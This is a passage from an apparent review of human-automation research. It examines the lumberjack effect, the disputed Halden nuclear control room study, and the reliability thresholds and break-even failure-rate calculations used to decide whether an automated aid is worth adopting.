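People often miss the first failure of automation that has worked until then, but detect later failures more reliably. After the first failure, they know the automation can fail and may know where to look. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, earlier takeovers also made drivers faster at taking over again.

An average over many failures can hide how often people miss the first one. Suppose half the participants in an experiment notice the first failure and 90% notice each of the next nine. The average detection rate is 86%, but the relevant figure for an operator who meets only one failure in a career is 50%.

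Molloy and Parasuraman drew attention to this problem in 1996, yet few researchers have tested people on a single failure. One reason is that each participant then provides only one response, so an experiment needs many more people. If 60% of people notice a failure with one aid and 40% with another, researchers would need nearly 100 people per aid to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, whereas the Berlin experiment had 14.

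A poor response to the first failure makes the lumberjack effect larger only if the response is worse with an advanced aid than with a simple one. In that case, averaging the first failure with later ones hides part of the trade-off. If people respond equally badly with both aids, averaging understates the harm of the first failure with each aid but does not hide a difference between them.

The evidence is mixed on whether a first failure does the most harm at the highest degree of automation. It did in the robotic arm experiment but not in the Berlin one, possibly because only the Berlin participants had been told to expect mistakes. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, a difference between degrees of automation persisted even after repeated failures.

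Loft raises a problem that could bias experiments in the opposite direction. Experimenters usually spread a fixed number of failures at random, so participants can learn how often the automation fails but not when it will fail. In aviation and defence, Loft has observed operators who know the conditions in which their automation is unreliable and can predict when they will have to step in. Laboratory results may therefore overstate the harm from failures that experienced operators can anticipate, such as a lane-keeping system performing poorly in heavy rain, though pilots had no such pattern from which to predict the MCAS failures.

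As automation becomes more reliable, a larger share of its failures will be the first an operator has encountered. If an aid errs once in 10,000 cases and an operator handles 1,000 cases a year, that operator will encounter an error about once a decade. If the aid errs in one case out of five, the first error will probably come on the first day. Greater reliability thus reduces the number of failures but may make each one harder to handle, so people making decisions about automation need to know both how often it fails and how much harm a failure does at that rate. An experiment with frequent failures can't measure that harm for near-perfect automation, however many people take part.

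## The nuclear control room study and the dispute over complex work

Most of the experiments so far tested students on simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested for the lumberjack effect in licensed nuclear operators, using a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a control room that models the whole plant. Crews with more automation handled a failure no worse than crews with less, and their situation awareness appeared to rise with automation. Wickens and three colleagues published a critique in the same journal issue, Endsley published another in 2024, and Jamieson and Skraaning have answered both.

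### What the crews did

The data were much older than the article. Jamieson and Skraaning report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that the experiment took place in 2002 at the Halden laboratory in Norway, which runs full-scope simulators for research. It studied computerised procedures and was not designed to test the lumberjack effect.

Nuclear crews follow written procedures for most tasks, and a computerised system can take over part of that work. Eight crews of three operators each went through four scenarios, one by hand and the others with three increasing degrees of procedure automation. Every scenario had three phases:

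1. The crew spent about 30 minutes testing the system that relieves pressure in the plant, which meant opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open.
2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant brought the relief system into use. The stuck valve now threatened a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant unless the crew closed a block valve.
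3. The reactor shut down automatically, the relief system opened again, and the crew again had to close the block valve.

The stuck valve and the disturbance differed between scenarios. One disturbance was a leak in the turbine hall, and another was the loss of a condenser cooling pump. The researchers assigned the scenarios to the degrees of automation at random.

| Measure | As the degree of automation rose |
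|---|---|
| Time to respond to the failure | No significant change |
| Task performance in the failure | No significant change |
| Workload | No significant change |
| Situation awareness, by questionnaire | Rose (p = .01, 30% of variance) |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Got worse (41% of variance) |
| Operators' ratings of staying in the loop | Got worse (20% of variance) |

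The awareness result is weaker than the 30% suggests. Both that figure and the p value come from a test for a steady rise across the four conditions, which treats the four degrees as equally spaced even though an ordinal scale does not justify this. Jamieson and Skraaning also report a general test for any difference between the conditions, which gave p = .05 and an F value corresponding to about 11% of the variance. The results for the two ratings come from the general test, so 11% is the fairer comparison.

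### Whether the automation failed

Wickens and colleagues object that the procedure system kept working when a valve broke. They argue that in a proper test the procedure system would have disappeared, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a critical state of the plant. They find it unsurprising that recovery did not suffer, since the crews still had a working aid.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the stuck valve did stop the automation. The procedure system could not move to the next step because the plant did not meet the conditions for it. Endsley agrees with most of the critique but accepts the valve failure as representative of many real automation failures.

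Endsley and the two experimenters have the stronger argument here. The operators' system normally took them through the procedure but now could not, and a designer would want to know how they cope with that. However, the scenario did not include wrong instructions, so the Halden result does not show how operators respond to misleading advice, which caused much of the harm in the student experiments.

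### The missing routine measure

The study also had no measure of routine performance, a limitation acknowledged in its article. It therefore cannot show whether there was a trade-off, or whether the higher degrees of automation helped the crews at all. If an aid makes no difference in normal work, it could easily have no effect during a failure either.

Jamieson and Skraaning have classified the experiment's null result inconsistently. In the table of their 2018 article, they listed it under routine performance, but two years later they presented it as failure performance.

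An earlier experiment partly fills the gap. Participants worked with three levels of procedure automation in a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the automated procedures made routine work more efficient (p < .014) and had no effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. A sceptic of the trade-off would predict this pattern. However, the degrees of freedom in the published test imply only six participants. Most were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone instead of in crews, and they did not have to use the automation. The original report concluded that detecting such effects would require more sensitive measures.

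The lack of a routine performance measure matters less for testing the prediction that recovery from failure gets worse as automation increases. If recovery does not get worse, the prediction is wrong for that setting, regardless of routine performance.

### A questionnaire about importance

After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant parameters, such as a pressure or temperature, had been to the course of events. The researchers counted how many of these ratings agreed with judgements that process experts had made in advance.

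Wickens and colleagues argue that this measures the wrong thing, because an operator may know that a valve's state is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also suspect that the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. Endsley adds that no published work had validated it, and that operators who answered at the end might have worked out only then what had been going on. Loft sympathizes with the difficulty of interrupting a realistic simulation, but also doubts that the questionnaire captured awareness during the failure.

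Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no awareness measure is sufficiently validated for process control. The stuck valve kept causing trouble throughout each scenario, so operators were not recalling an isolated event. Halden researchers had designed the questionnaire as a cheaper substitute for an eye-tracking measure. In two studies, the eye-tracking measure correlated at about .5 in magnitude with a conventional test that pauses the simulation to ask questions. Those correlations support the eye-tracking measure, but they do not show that the questionnaire agrees with it or with the conventional test.

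Endsley also pointed to the overlapping confidence intervals of the four conditions, but Jamieson and Skraaning are right to object. Each operator worked in all four conditions. If the operators' usual scores were 20 points apart and every operator scored two points higher in one condition than in another, the intervals would overlap even though the difference was consistent.

The same feature of the design weakens the objection about general knowledge, since each operator brings the same knowledge to every condition. The objection about importance and state is much harder to answer. Operators agreed more with experts about what mattered when their procedures were more automated. But they may have learned this from the procedure system, if it drew their attention to the relevant parameters, and still have been slow to see what the plant was doing.

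Jamieson and Skraaning complain of a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis freely accepted indirect measures of awareness. They have a point, since the meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as lost awareness. But that is a reason to trust the meta-analysis less on awareness, and it doesn't make the questionnaire any better.

### What eight crews can show

Eight crews are very few for a study whose main finding is the absence of an effect. If two conditions are compared across eight crews, the study has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the individual crews' differences between conditions. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which could matter a good deal in a nuclear plant, with the same probability would take about 34 crews.

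Jamieson and Skraaning accept that their statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists, may have been somewhat weak for response time and task performance. They therefore added equivalent data from two more scenarios from the same series of experiments. This raised the power to .94, and the degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). Endsley's critique repeats the sample size objection without mentioning this reanalysis.

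The reanalysis makes a large effect on recovery unlikely in these scenarios. But its power of .94 applies to an effect of a particular size, and it could still miss a smaller one. Extra scenarios also do not add the variety that extra crews would. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that lumberjack effects outside the laboratory are trivially small, and data like these cannot distinguish a small effect from none.

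Loft proposes using Bayes factors instead of arguing about significance. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 6 in favour of no effect means the results are six times as probable if automation makes no difference as if it does. Loft treats a factor above 3 as weak evidence, above 5 as moderate and above 10 as strong, and suggests reanalysing the Halden study and the other studies of experts this way. Jamieson and Skraaning find the method attractive but worry that the answer depends on subjective assumptions made beforehand.

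A Bayes factor depends on how large the effect is assumed to be if it exists. Under a common default assumption, if recovery in the eight crews had shown no average trend across the four degrees of automation, the Bayes factor for no effect would be about 3. Even a perfectly flat result in the original experiment could therefore have provided only weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. The enlarged data might provide stronger evidence, and the calculation would be worth doing.

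### What the operators thought

The operators' own opinions fit the lumberjack effect better than anything else in the study. As the degree of automation rose, they reported poorer cooperation with it and more trouble staying in the loop, meaning keeping up with events and being able to control them. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight. Loft agrees, because experienced operators have a good sense of how close they are to their limits and may have recognised that one more unexpected event would be too much for them.

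Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lumberjack effect is not a prediction about how people feel about automation. Operators may have disliked the higher degrees of automation because the system was new to them, they disapproved of automation in general, or they guessed what the experimenters expected.

Any of these is possible. The operators' opinions are no substitute for a measured loss of performance, but they are a reasonable warning. The crews may have had to work harder to achieve the same results, but then their workload should have risen, and it did not. Testing Loft's explanation would require harder scenarios than these. With ratings this clear, a designer would want to ask the operators what had bothered them before installing the system.

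### Order, surprise and competing tasks

All four scenarios included a stuck relief valve, so Endsley argues that crews would hardly have been surprised after the first one. Endsley also criticises the lack of any reported test for order effects, such as crews improving with practice.

According to Jamieson and Skraaning, each crew received the conditions in a separate random order, as this type of design requires. They also deny that crews simply learned the answer. Some crews discovered that they should close the block valve, some tried less productive methods, and some never solved the problem. Crews also varied in when they applied the solution from one scenario to the next.

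Randomisation protects against systematic bias, but with eight crews an uneven order can easily arise by chance. The experimenters could have arranged for each degree of automation to come first for two crews, second for two crews, and so on, and Jamieson and Skraaning concede that this would have been good practice. Any order effects are more likely to have added noise than to have hidden a large trend.

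Changing the order of scenarios cannot solve the separate problem of surprise. A crew meets its first stuck valve only once, and counting only first scenarios would leave about two crews per degree of automation. The study measured how crews handle a kind of fault they have reason to expect, so the poor response to a first failure remains untested in this setting.

Endsley suggests two further reasons for the null result: the crews were working through a checklist without other tasks competing for their attention, and the procedure display may have shown clearly what the automation was doing. Jamieson and Skraaning call the first claim grossly incorrect, because their operators had to watch for new deviations while diagnosing several accumulating problems at once. Their description of the scenarios supports them. Good display design may have helped, but the experiment did not vary it.

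### A general rule or a tendency

The underlying disagreement is about what the lumberjack effect claims. Jamieson and Skraaning read it as a universal prediction that more automation makes recovery worse. On that reading, its defenders must either show the effect in realistic work or change the model, and listing conditions under which it might not appear is not enough. Endsley reads it as a claim that more automation makes trouble more likely, with factors such as training, display design and competing tasks determining how likely. On that reading, a few null results would be only weak evidence against it.

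Endsley is right that a tendency can have exceptions. But it should still appear as an average decline across enough studies, and it is fair to ask for that average in the settings where people want to apply the claim. Each condition added to the claim also makes it less useful to a designer, who needs to know in advance whether a new control room will be an exception.

Wickens and colleagues ask for less than Endsley does. They want more studies of this kind before anyone concludes that the effect does not apply to complex work. Jamieson and Skraaning replied to that critique in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), where they stand by their sceptical conclusions and continue to warn designers that evidence for the effect in complex work is lacking. The two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both sides agree that nobody has demonstrated the effect with expert crews in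 a realistic control room, but they disagree about what designers should assume in the meantime.

### The other studies of drones and air traffic

Both sides cite three older experiments from the 2014 meta-analysis. Calhoun and colleagues (2009) studied drone routing, and Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied air traffic controllers. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four simulated drones on attack missions. Jamieson and Skraaning count all three as evidence against the lumberjack effect, while Endsley points to trends in its favour.

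| Study | Participants | Comparison | Trend that Endsley cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues | 6 | Three degrees | Slower with more automation when it was unreliable (p = .16) |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 12, three at each degree | Four degrees | Worse at the highest degree (p = .07) |
| Metzger and Parasuraman | 20 controllers | With and without an aid | Worse with an unreliable aid than by hand (p = .14) |

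The drone-routing result is hard to interpret as evidence for or against the lumberjack effect. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes what appears to be the same experiment, and presents it as a first check of a new simulator. Participants took longer at the high level of automation because they spent time verifying an imperfect aid, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns people who have stopped checking. The aid was also imperfect throughout, which makes it hard to separate routine performance from failure performance.

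Endsley misdescribes the second study. At its highest degree of automation, the computer armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it. Performance was worst one step below that, where the computer predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but the difference was clear only when unexpected events were frequent. Cummings and Mitchell explain that participants fixated on the predictions and kept asking to postpone their targets, which added to their workload. A badly designed aid therefore caused the problem, which a simple ranking by degree of automation would not have predicted.

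The results at their highest degree of automation offer only weak evidence of the lumberjack effect. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, and an operator who missed the message could let the computer attack the target anyway. People at the highest degree understood current events best, yet they and the people working by hand destroyed more cancelled targets than people at the two intermediate degrees. The experiment produced only eight such errors, and the differences were not significant.

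The air traffic study tested skilled controllers on their own kind of work. According to Endsley, they did better with the aid in normal conditions (p = .01). But the unreliable condition always came last, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The study also compared one aid with none, which does not show what happens as the degree of automation rises. The two sides disagree about whether it measured situation awareness. Endsley says it did not, while the table in the 2018 article by Jamieson and Skraaning lists a correlation of zero for situation awareness.

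Jamieson and Skraaning treat non-significant results from six or 12 people as contradicting the lumberjack effect, and Endsley treats the same results as trends that support it. The samples are too small to justify either conclusion.

### Other studies of nuclear operations

A more recent nuclear experiment found the opposite result on awareness. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021), 20 nuclear engineering students dealt with a simulated ruptured tube in a steam generator. Each student used paper procedures, the same procedures on a screen, and a computer-based version that automatically displayed the readings and controls needed for each step. At a random moment, the experimenters froze the simulation for three minutes and asked the students about the state of the plant.

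The computer-based procedures improved task performance and reduced workload compared with paper ones. But the overall awareness score fell by 0.165 on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1. Students perceived less of what was on the displays and were worse at predicting what would happen next, though their understanding of what the readings meant did not change significantly. Qing and colleagues think that students concentrated on the screen showing the procedure and looked less at the other three.

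The students had never operated a plant and worked alone, so licensed crews might behave differently. The automation also never failed during the experiment. Still, the experiment suggests how both awareness results could be true. A system that brings up the right readings may teach people which ones matter, which is what the Halden questionnaire tested, while making them less likely to notice anything it does not bring up. Giving both tests to the same crews would show whether this explanation is right.

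Halden also studied much higher automation in a 2009 experiment, in which an automatic system took the plant from a cold start to half power and operators helped only when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for moments when operators had lost touch with the plant. They found 17 probable cases and, after experts had analysed them, concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. This counts against the idea that high automation inevitably leaves operators lost. But the experiment did not include a comparison with lower automation, so it cannot show whether operators would have coped better with less.

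Jamieson and Skraaning used data from 1998 to try to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, based on counts and durations of automatic and manual activity. Almost any ranking was possible depending on the formula, which shows why such comparisons are difficult. The procedure experiments avoided this problem because the experimenters could change one system and leave the rest of the plant alone.

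In 2024, Jamieson and Skraaning announced that the successor to the Halden project would include tests of systemic failures. These tests should make the failures more realistic, but they would provide evidence about the lumberjack effect only if they also repeated the same failure at different degrees of automation.

### Accidents involving expert crews

In response to the Halden study, Endsley also argues that automation problems plainly occur outside laboratories. The evidence is the 26 aircraft accidents and incidents from Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) that Endsley classified by cause.

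Some of these cases fit the proposed causes closely. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine while on autopilot. The autopilot compensated, hiding the growing problem from the crew, until it reached the limits of its control. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft went into a steep dive before the crew recovered. The crew were professionals doing their normal work, so expertise does not fully protect people from these failures.

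But the table that appears to be Endsley's source lists examples that illustrate problems with cockpits, and 24 of its 26 cases date from 1972 to 1996. Some have little visible connection with the degree of automation. For example, the cause given for a 2005 runway overrun in Chicago is the pilot's late use of reverse thrust. Because the cases were assembled as illustrations, the percentages Endsley calculated from them cannot show how common a problem is beyond the list.

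Trends in accidents are also easy to misread. Insurance Journal (2018) reports that airline disasters have become rarer, but that a growing share of them are related to automation. It also cites a 2013 US Federal Aviation Administration report on a different set of 26 accidents, more than 60% of which involved pilot errors after abrupt events in automated systems. The share of accidents related to automation can grow even if their number does not. If 10 of 100 accidents a year were related to automation, and safety improvements eliminated 80 of the others, the share would rise from 10% to 50% while the number stayed at 10.

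Suppose, as an invented example, that simpler aircraft make one million flights and have five accidents after automation failures, while more automated aircraft make ten million flights and have 20. The more automated aircraft are safer per flight, with two such accidents per million flights instead of five. Now suppose that the automation failed 500 times on the simpler aircraft and 1,000 times on the more automated ones. Crews recovered from 99% of failures on the simpler aircraft and 98% on the more automated ones, so they handled failures worse even though flying was safer. Investigators could find this pattern only if they also counted the failures from which crews recovered, which rarely appear in lists of accidents.

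## Calculating whether routine gains outweigh failure costs

Crews can have fewer accidents even if they recover from a smaller share of failures. Anyone choosing between two degrees of automation therefore has to weigh what the higher degree gains in routine work against what it loses in a failure, taking into account how often failures happen.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a simple method for a related choice, whether a person or a machine should watch a system for faults. It requires the rates at which each would miss a fault or raise a false alarm, the probability of a fault, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. The better choice is the one with the better average result, known as its expected value. Counting only costs, the average per case is:

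cost = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the probability of a fault, m is the share of faults missed, and f is the share of fault-free cases that set off a false alarm. M and F are the costs of a miss and a false alarm.

In an invented example, a nurse misses 20% of pump faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of fault-free cases, while an automatic monitor has a 5% rate for both errors. A miss causes 1,000 units of harm and a false alarm causes 10. If one case in 100 has a fault, the average harm per case is about 2.1 units with the nurse and 1.0 with the monitor. If only one case in 1,000 has a fault, it is 0.3 with the nurse and 0.55 with the monitor. The better choice changes from the monitor to the nurse when faults are rarer, even though their error rates stay the same.

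### The break-even failure rate

Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare different modes of automation. For two degrees of automation, p becomes the probability that the automation itself fails. Suppose the higher degree gains g in each routine case and loses l more in each failure. It pays on average if:

(1 − p) × g > p × l

Adding p × g to both sides gives g > p × (g + l), so the higher degree pays when:

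p < g / (g + l)

Suppose an aid that recommends treatments saves a clinician 2 minutes per patient when it works, compared with one that only makes diagnoses, but adds 198 minutes when it fails. The break-even failure rate is 2 / (2 + 198), or 1%.

| Failure rate | Minutes gained in 1,000 cases | Minutes lost in 1,000 cases | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,998 | 198 | +1,800 |
| 0.5% | 1,990 | 990 | +1,000 |
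| 1% | 1,980 | 1,980 | 0 |
| 2% | 1,960 | 3,960 | −2,000 |

The loss l is the difference in recovery time between the two degrees of automation, which is easy to confuse with the total recovery time. If recovering from a failure takes 300 minutes with the diagnosing aid and 498 with the recommending one, l is 198. A hospital that used 498 instead would calculate a break-even rate of 0.4% and might reject an aid that would have saved it time.

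The lumberjack effect is the claim that both g and l are above zero. If l is close to zero in nuclear control rooms, as Jamieson and Skraaning suspect, a higher degree of automation that improves routine work there will have a net benefit at almost any failure rate. Even a clear lumberjack effect may not matter much in practice. In the invented hospital example at the start, the software that recommends treatments raised correct treatments from 85 to 95 per 100 when it was right and lowered them from 70 to 50 when it was wrong. With g at 10 and l at 20, the software increases correct treatments overall as long as it is wrong less than a third of the time.

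The rule assumes that both systems fail equally often, which is doubtful for systems at different stages. Software that recommends treatments can fail because its diagnosis is wrong or because it chooses badly after a correct diagnosis. Suppose a routine case takes 10 minutes with the diagnosing aid and 8 with the recommending aid, while a failure takes 60 minutes with the first and 258 with the second. If both fail in 0.5% of cases, the recommending aid is faster on average, at 9.25 minutes against 10.25. If the recommending aid instead fails in 1% of cases, its average rises to 10.5 minutes, making it slower than the diagnosing aid.

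The routine gain also has to account for the time people spend checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system, check the result, and redo the task after finding an error. Checking takes more work as it becomes more thorough, because people find the obvious errors first and may need an independent calculation or an expert to find the rest.

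Suppose a task takes 20 minutes by hand and the AI gets it right 90% of the time. With a 5-minute check that catches 80% of errors, the average time per task is 6.6 minutes, including redoing the work when the check finds an error, and 2% of results are still wrong. With a 15-minute check that catches 95% of errors, the average is 16.9 minutes and 0.5% are still wrong. The longer check takes more than 11 extra hours of work for each additional error it catches. That is far too much for a routine email but could be justified for a drug dose.

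### Rarer failures that people handle worse

People tend to respond worse to rarer failures, so l usually depends on p, and this can change the total. In a hypothetical example, automation fails in 1% of cases and people miss 40% of the failures. An improved version fails in only 0.1% of cases, but people miss 80% of the failures.

| | Original version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 10,000 cases | 100 | 10 |
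| Share of failures that people miss | 40% | 80% |
| Missed failures in 10,000 cases | 40 | 8 |
| Missed failures as a share of all cases | 0.4% | 0.08% |

People are twice as likely to miss a failure with the improved version, yet they miss only a fifth as many overall. Total harm can therefore fall even if people handle each failure worse. A worse response can also offset greater reliability only up to a point, because people can't miss more than 100% of failures. A miss rate that starts at 40% can grow by a factor of 2.5 at most, so any improvement that cuts failures by more than that must reduce the number missed.

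The total harm could still increase if each missed failure did much more damage, for instance because people discovered it later. In this example, each missed failure would have to do more than five times as much damage as before.

For the same reason, an l measured in an experiment with frequent failures is probably too low for a hospital whose software rarely fails. If the true loss were 398 minutes instead of 198, the break-even rate in the earlier example would drop from 1% to 0.5%. The recommending aid would still save time overall at one failure in 1,000, but by a smaller margin.

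### How reliable a diagnostic aid has to be

Researchers have estimated a break-even rate from data for only one kind of automation: diagnostic aids, which tell people whether something is present or wrong. Wickens and Dixon (2007) did so by comparing people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the method and repeats the analysis more rigorously.

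Wickens and Dixon reported using 35 comparisons from 16 studies. They scored each one +1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly harmed it and 0 otherwise. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2 where a study had tested several reliabilities. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%. Below 70%, an aid was more likely to hurt than to help. Wickens later put the threshold for air traffic conflict detection at 75%.

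At the 70% threshold, an aid breaks even while failing 30% of the time. If gains and losses are constant, the rule above puts l at about 2.3 times g, so a wrong answer did roughly twice as much harm as a right answer did good. That ratio comes from laboratory tasks in which people knew the aid made mistakes. It would be much higher for a medical aid that saves a minute when right and injures a patient when wrong, so an aid that is right more than 70% of the time is not necessarily good enough to use.

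An aid that is right 65% of the time can harm performance only if people rely on it or it distracts them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* puts the threshold for a useful aid at about 75% reliability and notes that people may keep relying on a less reliable one even when they would do better to ignore it. A person who is right 80% of the time alone but always follows an aid that is 65% reliable will be right 65% of the time.

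Rein and colleagues used 34 comparisons from 12 studies, nine of which Wickens and Dixon had also used. They replaced the scores with effect sizes. Their line crossed zero benefit at 65% reliability, close to Wickens and Dixon's result, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped.

The evidence for any threshold is limited. All the harmful effects came from two studies by one research group, both using similar flying tasks. Without those two studies there is no crossover, because none of the other ten found that an aid did harm. The interval may also be too narrow, since Rein and colleagues resampled the 34 comparisons as if they were independent, even though some came from the same study.

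A more basic problem is defining reliability as the share of all cases an aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no warning. If one case in 100 is a real conflict, an aid that never gives a warning is 99% reliable and useless. This mattered when Rein and colleagues evaluated a conflict probe, a program that warns controllers when aircraft are on course to come too close. The probe's reliability was comfortably above the threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, and well below if they counted none.

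*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that modest accuracy does not make an aid unsafe. It calculates that if a researcher finds 80% of hazards and an AI assistant independently finds 70%, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the researcher accepts every valid warning and is unaffected by false ones. Under these assumptions, an assistant that found only 10% of hazards would still help, and no aid could ever do the harm that the threshold was meant to detect.

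*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides a better challenge because it measured what people did. An AI model was right on 46 (38%) of the 122 questions where it had low confidence. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on those 46 questions and made no significant difference on the other 76. The aid therefore helped on balance, even though its accuracy was far below 70%. But two suggestions can narrow down a question with many possible answers even if the first is usually wrong, while a yes-or-no alarm that is right 38% of the time is worse than a coin toss. A single percentage is unlikely to suit both kinds of aid.

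There may also be an upper threshold of AI performance, above which the person should leave the decision to the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives one for people who treat an AI's advice as new information when it partly repeats what they already know. If the overlap is moderate, leaving the decision to the AI works best only when the AI is better than the person by some margin. If the overlap is severe, any advantage is enough, because the person has little to add and may weigh the advice wrongly. The result is mathematical, and the overlap would be hard to measure in a real workplace.

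### Predicting how often people will miss a failure

A designer cannot measure g and l for a system that doesn't exist yet. Wickens and others have therefore built models that predict how people will respond to a failure, starting with where they look. Wickens gives the basic equation as:

P(scan) = S − E + E + V

- **Salience (S)** is how strongly a display attracts attention, for example by flashing.
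- **Effort (the first E)** is the work of moving the eyes or head to it, which is why it is subtracted.
- **Expectancy (the second E)** is how often the person expects something to happen there.
- **Value (V)** is how much the task it serves matters.

The sum is a score rather than a probability, despite the P, because it can be negative or greater than one. The person looks more often at a display with a higher score than at its neighbours.

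Automation mainly changes expectancy. A driver steering by hand constantly sees the car drift and keeps looking at the lane. If the car steers itself smoothly for an hour, the driver sees little drift and looks less often, even though the lane matters as much as before.

Operators who check a display less often miss more failures when they have limited time to notice them. For example, if a robotic arm goes off course 10 seconds before it would hit something, an operator who looks at the display at random moments, every 5 seconds on average, has about a 14% chance of not looking during those 10 seconds. If the operator looks every 20 seconds on average, the chance is about 61%. These figures are invented, but they show how a modest change in how often operators look can greatly increase the number of collisions.

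*Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* describes a 2001 experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman that fits this account. Air traffic controllers had a highly reliable aid that predicted conflicts, but in one scenario it missed a conflict because it lacked information about a pilot's intended course change. Controllers who also missed the conflict had looked at the radar less than they did in the same scenario without the aid.

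Monitoring automation less is often reasonable. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* points out that people gain nothing by watching a very reliable machine whose failures do little damage, such as a home heating system. In the scanning equation, the machine's display has low expectancy and low value. An operator with other work may allocate attention sensibly and still miss an important failure.

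The robotic arm model applies the equation in three steps. It predicts how often operators look at each display, then how long they will take to look at the one showing that the arm is off course, and finally how often the delay will lead to a collision or near miss.

Operators did worse than the model predicted, even though its predictions correlated highly with the results. A high correlation doesn't rule out predictions that are consistently too low. If the model predicted collision rates of 5%, 10% and 20% and the true rates were 10%, 20% and 40%, the correlation would still be 1. A designer who used those predictions in a break-even calculation would underestimate the expected harm from failures by half.

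### Software for comparing designs

Angelia Sebok, Wickens and others built such models into three tools for NASA, so designers could compare systems without running an experiment on each.

| Tool | What a designer can compare | Test of its predictions |
|---|---|---|
| ADAT | Layouts and modes of the flight computer in a cockpit | Ranked three designs in the order experts expected |
| MIDAS-FAST | Degrees of automation for a robotic arm | Correlation of .97 with failure responses in three conditions |
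| S-PRINT | Responses to a sudden rise in workload after automation fails on a long space mission | Correlations of .99 with time to detect a fault and .88 with time to repair it, in four conditions |

ADAT checks how complicated the modes are and whether pilots are likely to notice a mode change, and it uses traffic-light colours to mark problems. The test of the tool did not measure how anyone responded to a failure. There were also only three designs to rank, so a random order would be right one time in six.

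Sebok, Wickens and colleagues describe the robotic arm tool in *MIDAS-FAST*. The user sets up a mission, and the software shows where a simulated operator would look, which cameras the operator would choose, and how workload and situation awareness would change. It also uses the scanning model to predict how the operator would respond to a failure.

S-PRINT covers a wider range of systems. One of its scenarios compares three fire systems: a smoke detector, a detector with a map showing where the smoke is, and one that adds a sprinkler. Sebok, Wickens and Sargent explain in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses* that the tool gives an automated system one penalty for its degree of automation, another for its reliability, and a third if nothing alerts the operator to the failure. The tool adds the three with equal weights and lengthens the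 operator's task times accordingly.

The reliability penalty is higher for more reliable systems because people respond worse to rare failures. This makes sense for predicting the response to one failure, but a designer who looked only at the penalty would prefer the less reliable system. Estimating total harm requires multiplying the penalty by the failure rate. The equal weights are also a simplification, as nobody has shown that one step in degree of automation slows people as much as one step in reliability.

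The tests of S-PRINT are encouraging but small. With four conditions, a correlation of at least .88 in either direction would arise by chance 12% of the time, and one of at least .99 would do so 1% of the time. The decision aid worked in two conditions and had failed in the other two, so much of the correlation could arise simply because people are slower without the aid. The degree of automation varied only for the robotic arm that participants were operating at the same time. The same aid failed each time, so the test did not show whether S-PRINT can predict how much worse people respond when a more automated aid fails.

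### Where the calculation breaks down

The failure rate is often unknown, especially for new systems. A hospital that has seen no failures in 100 cases can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%, three times the break-even rate in the example. It would need about 300 cases without a failure to rule out a rate of 1%, and about 300,000 to rule out one in 100,000. People are also bad at estimating such small probabilities. *Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* notes that they tend to treat one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as much the same, although the expected losses differ by a factor of 1,000.

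Even a well-measured failure rate can go out of date. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models systems whose reliability drifts, so that the same reported confidence comes to carry a higher risk of error. A hospital relying on last year's failure rate could fail to notice that failure costs now outweigh routine gains.

The decision does not always require an exact value of p. If the break-even rate is 1% and every plausible estimate lies between 0.01% and 0.1%, the decision is the same for all of them. The calculation is least useful when the losses from a failure are so large that the break-even rate is tiny. If a failure can kill a patient and the hospital counts a death as 10 million minutes, an aid that saves 2 minutes breaks even at about one failure in 5 million. The answer then depends almost entirely on a value the hospital chose and a failure rate it cannot measure.

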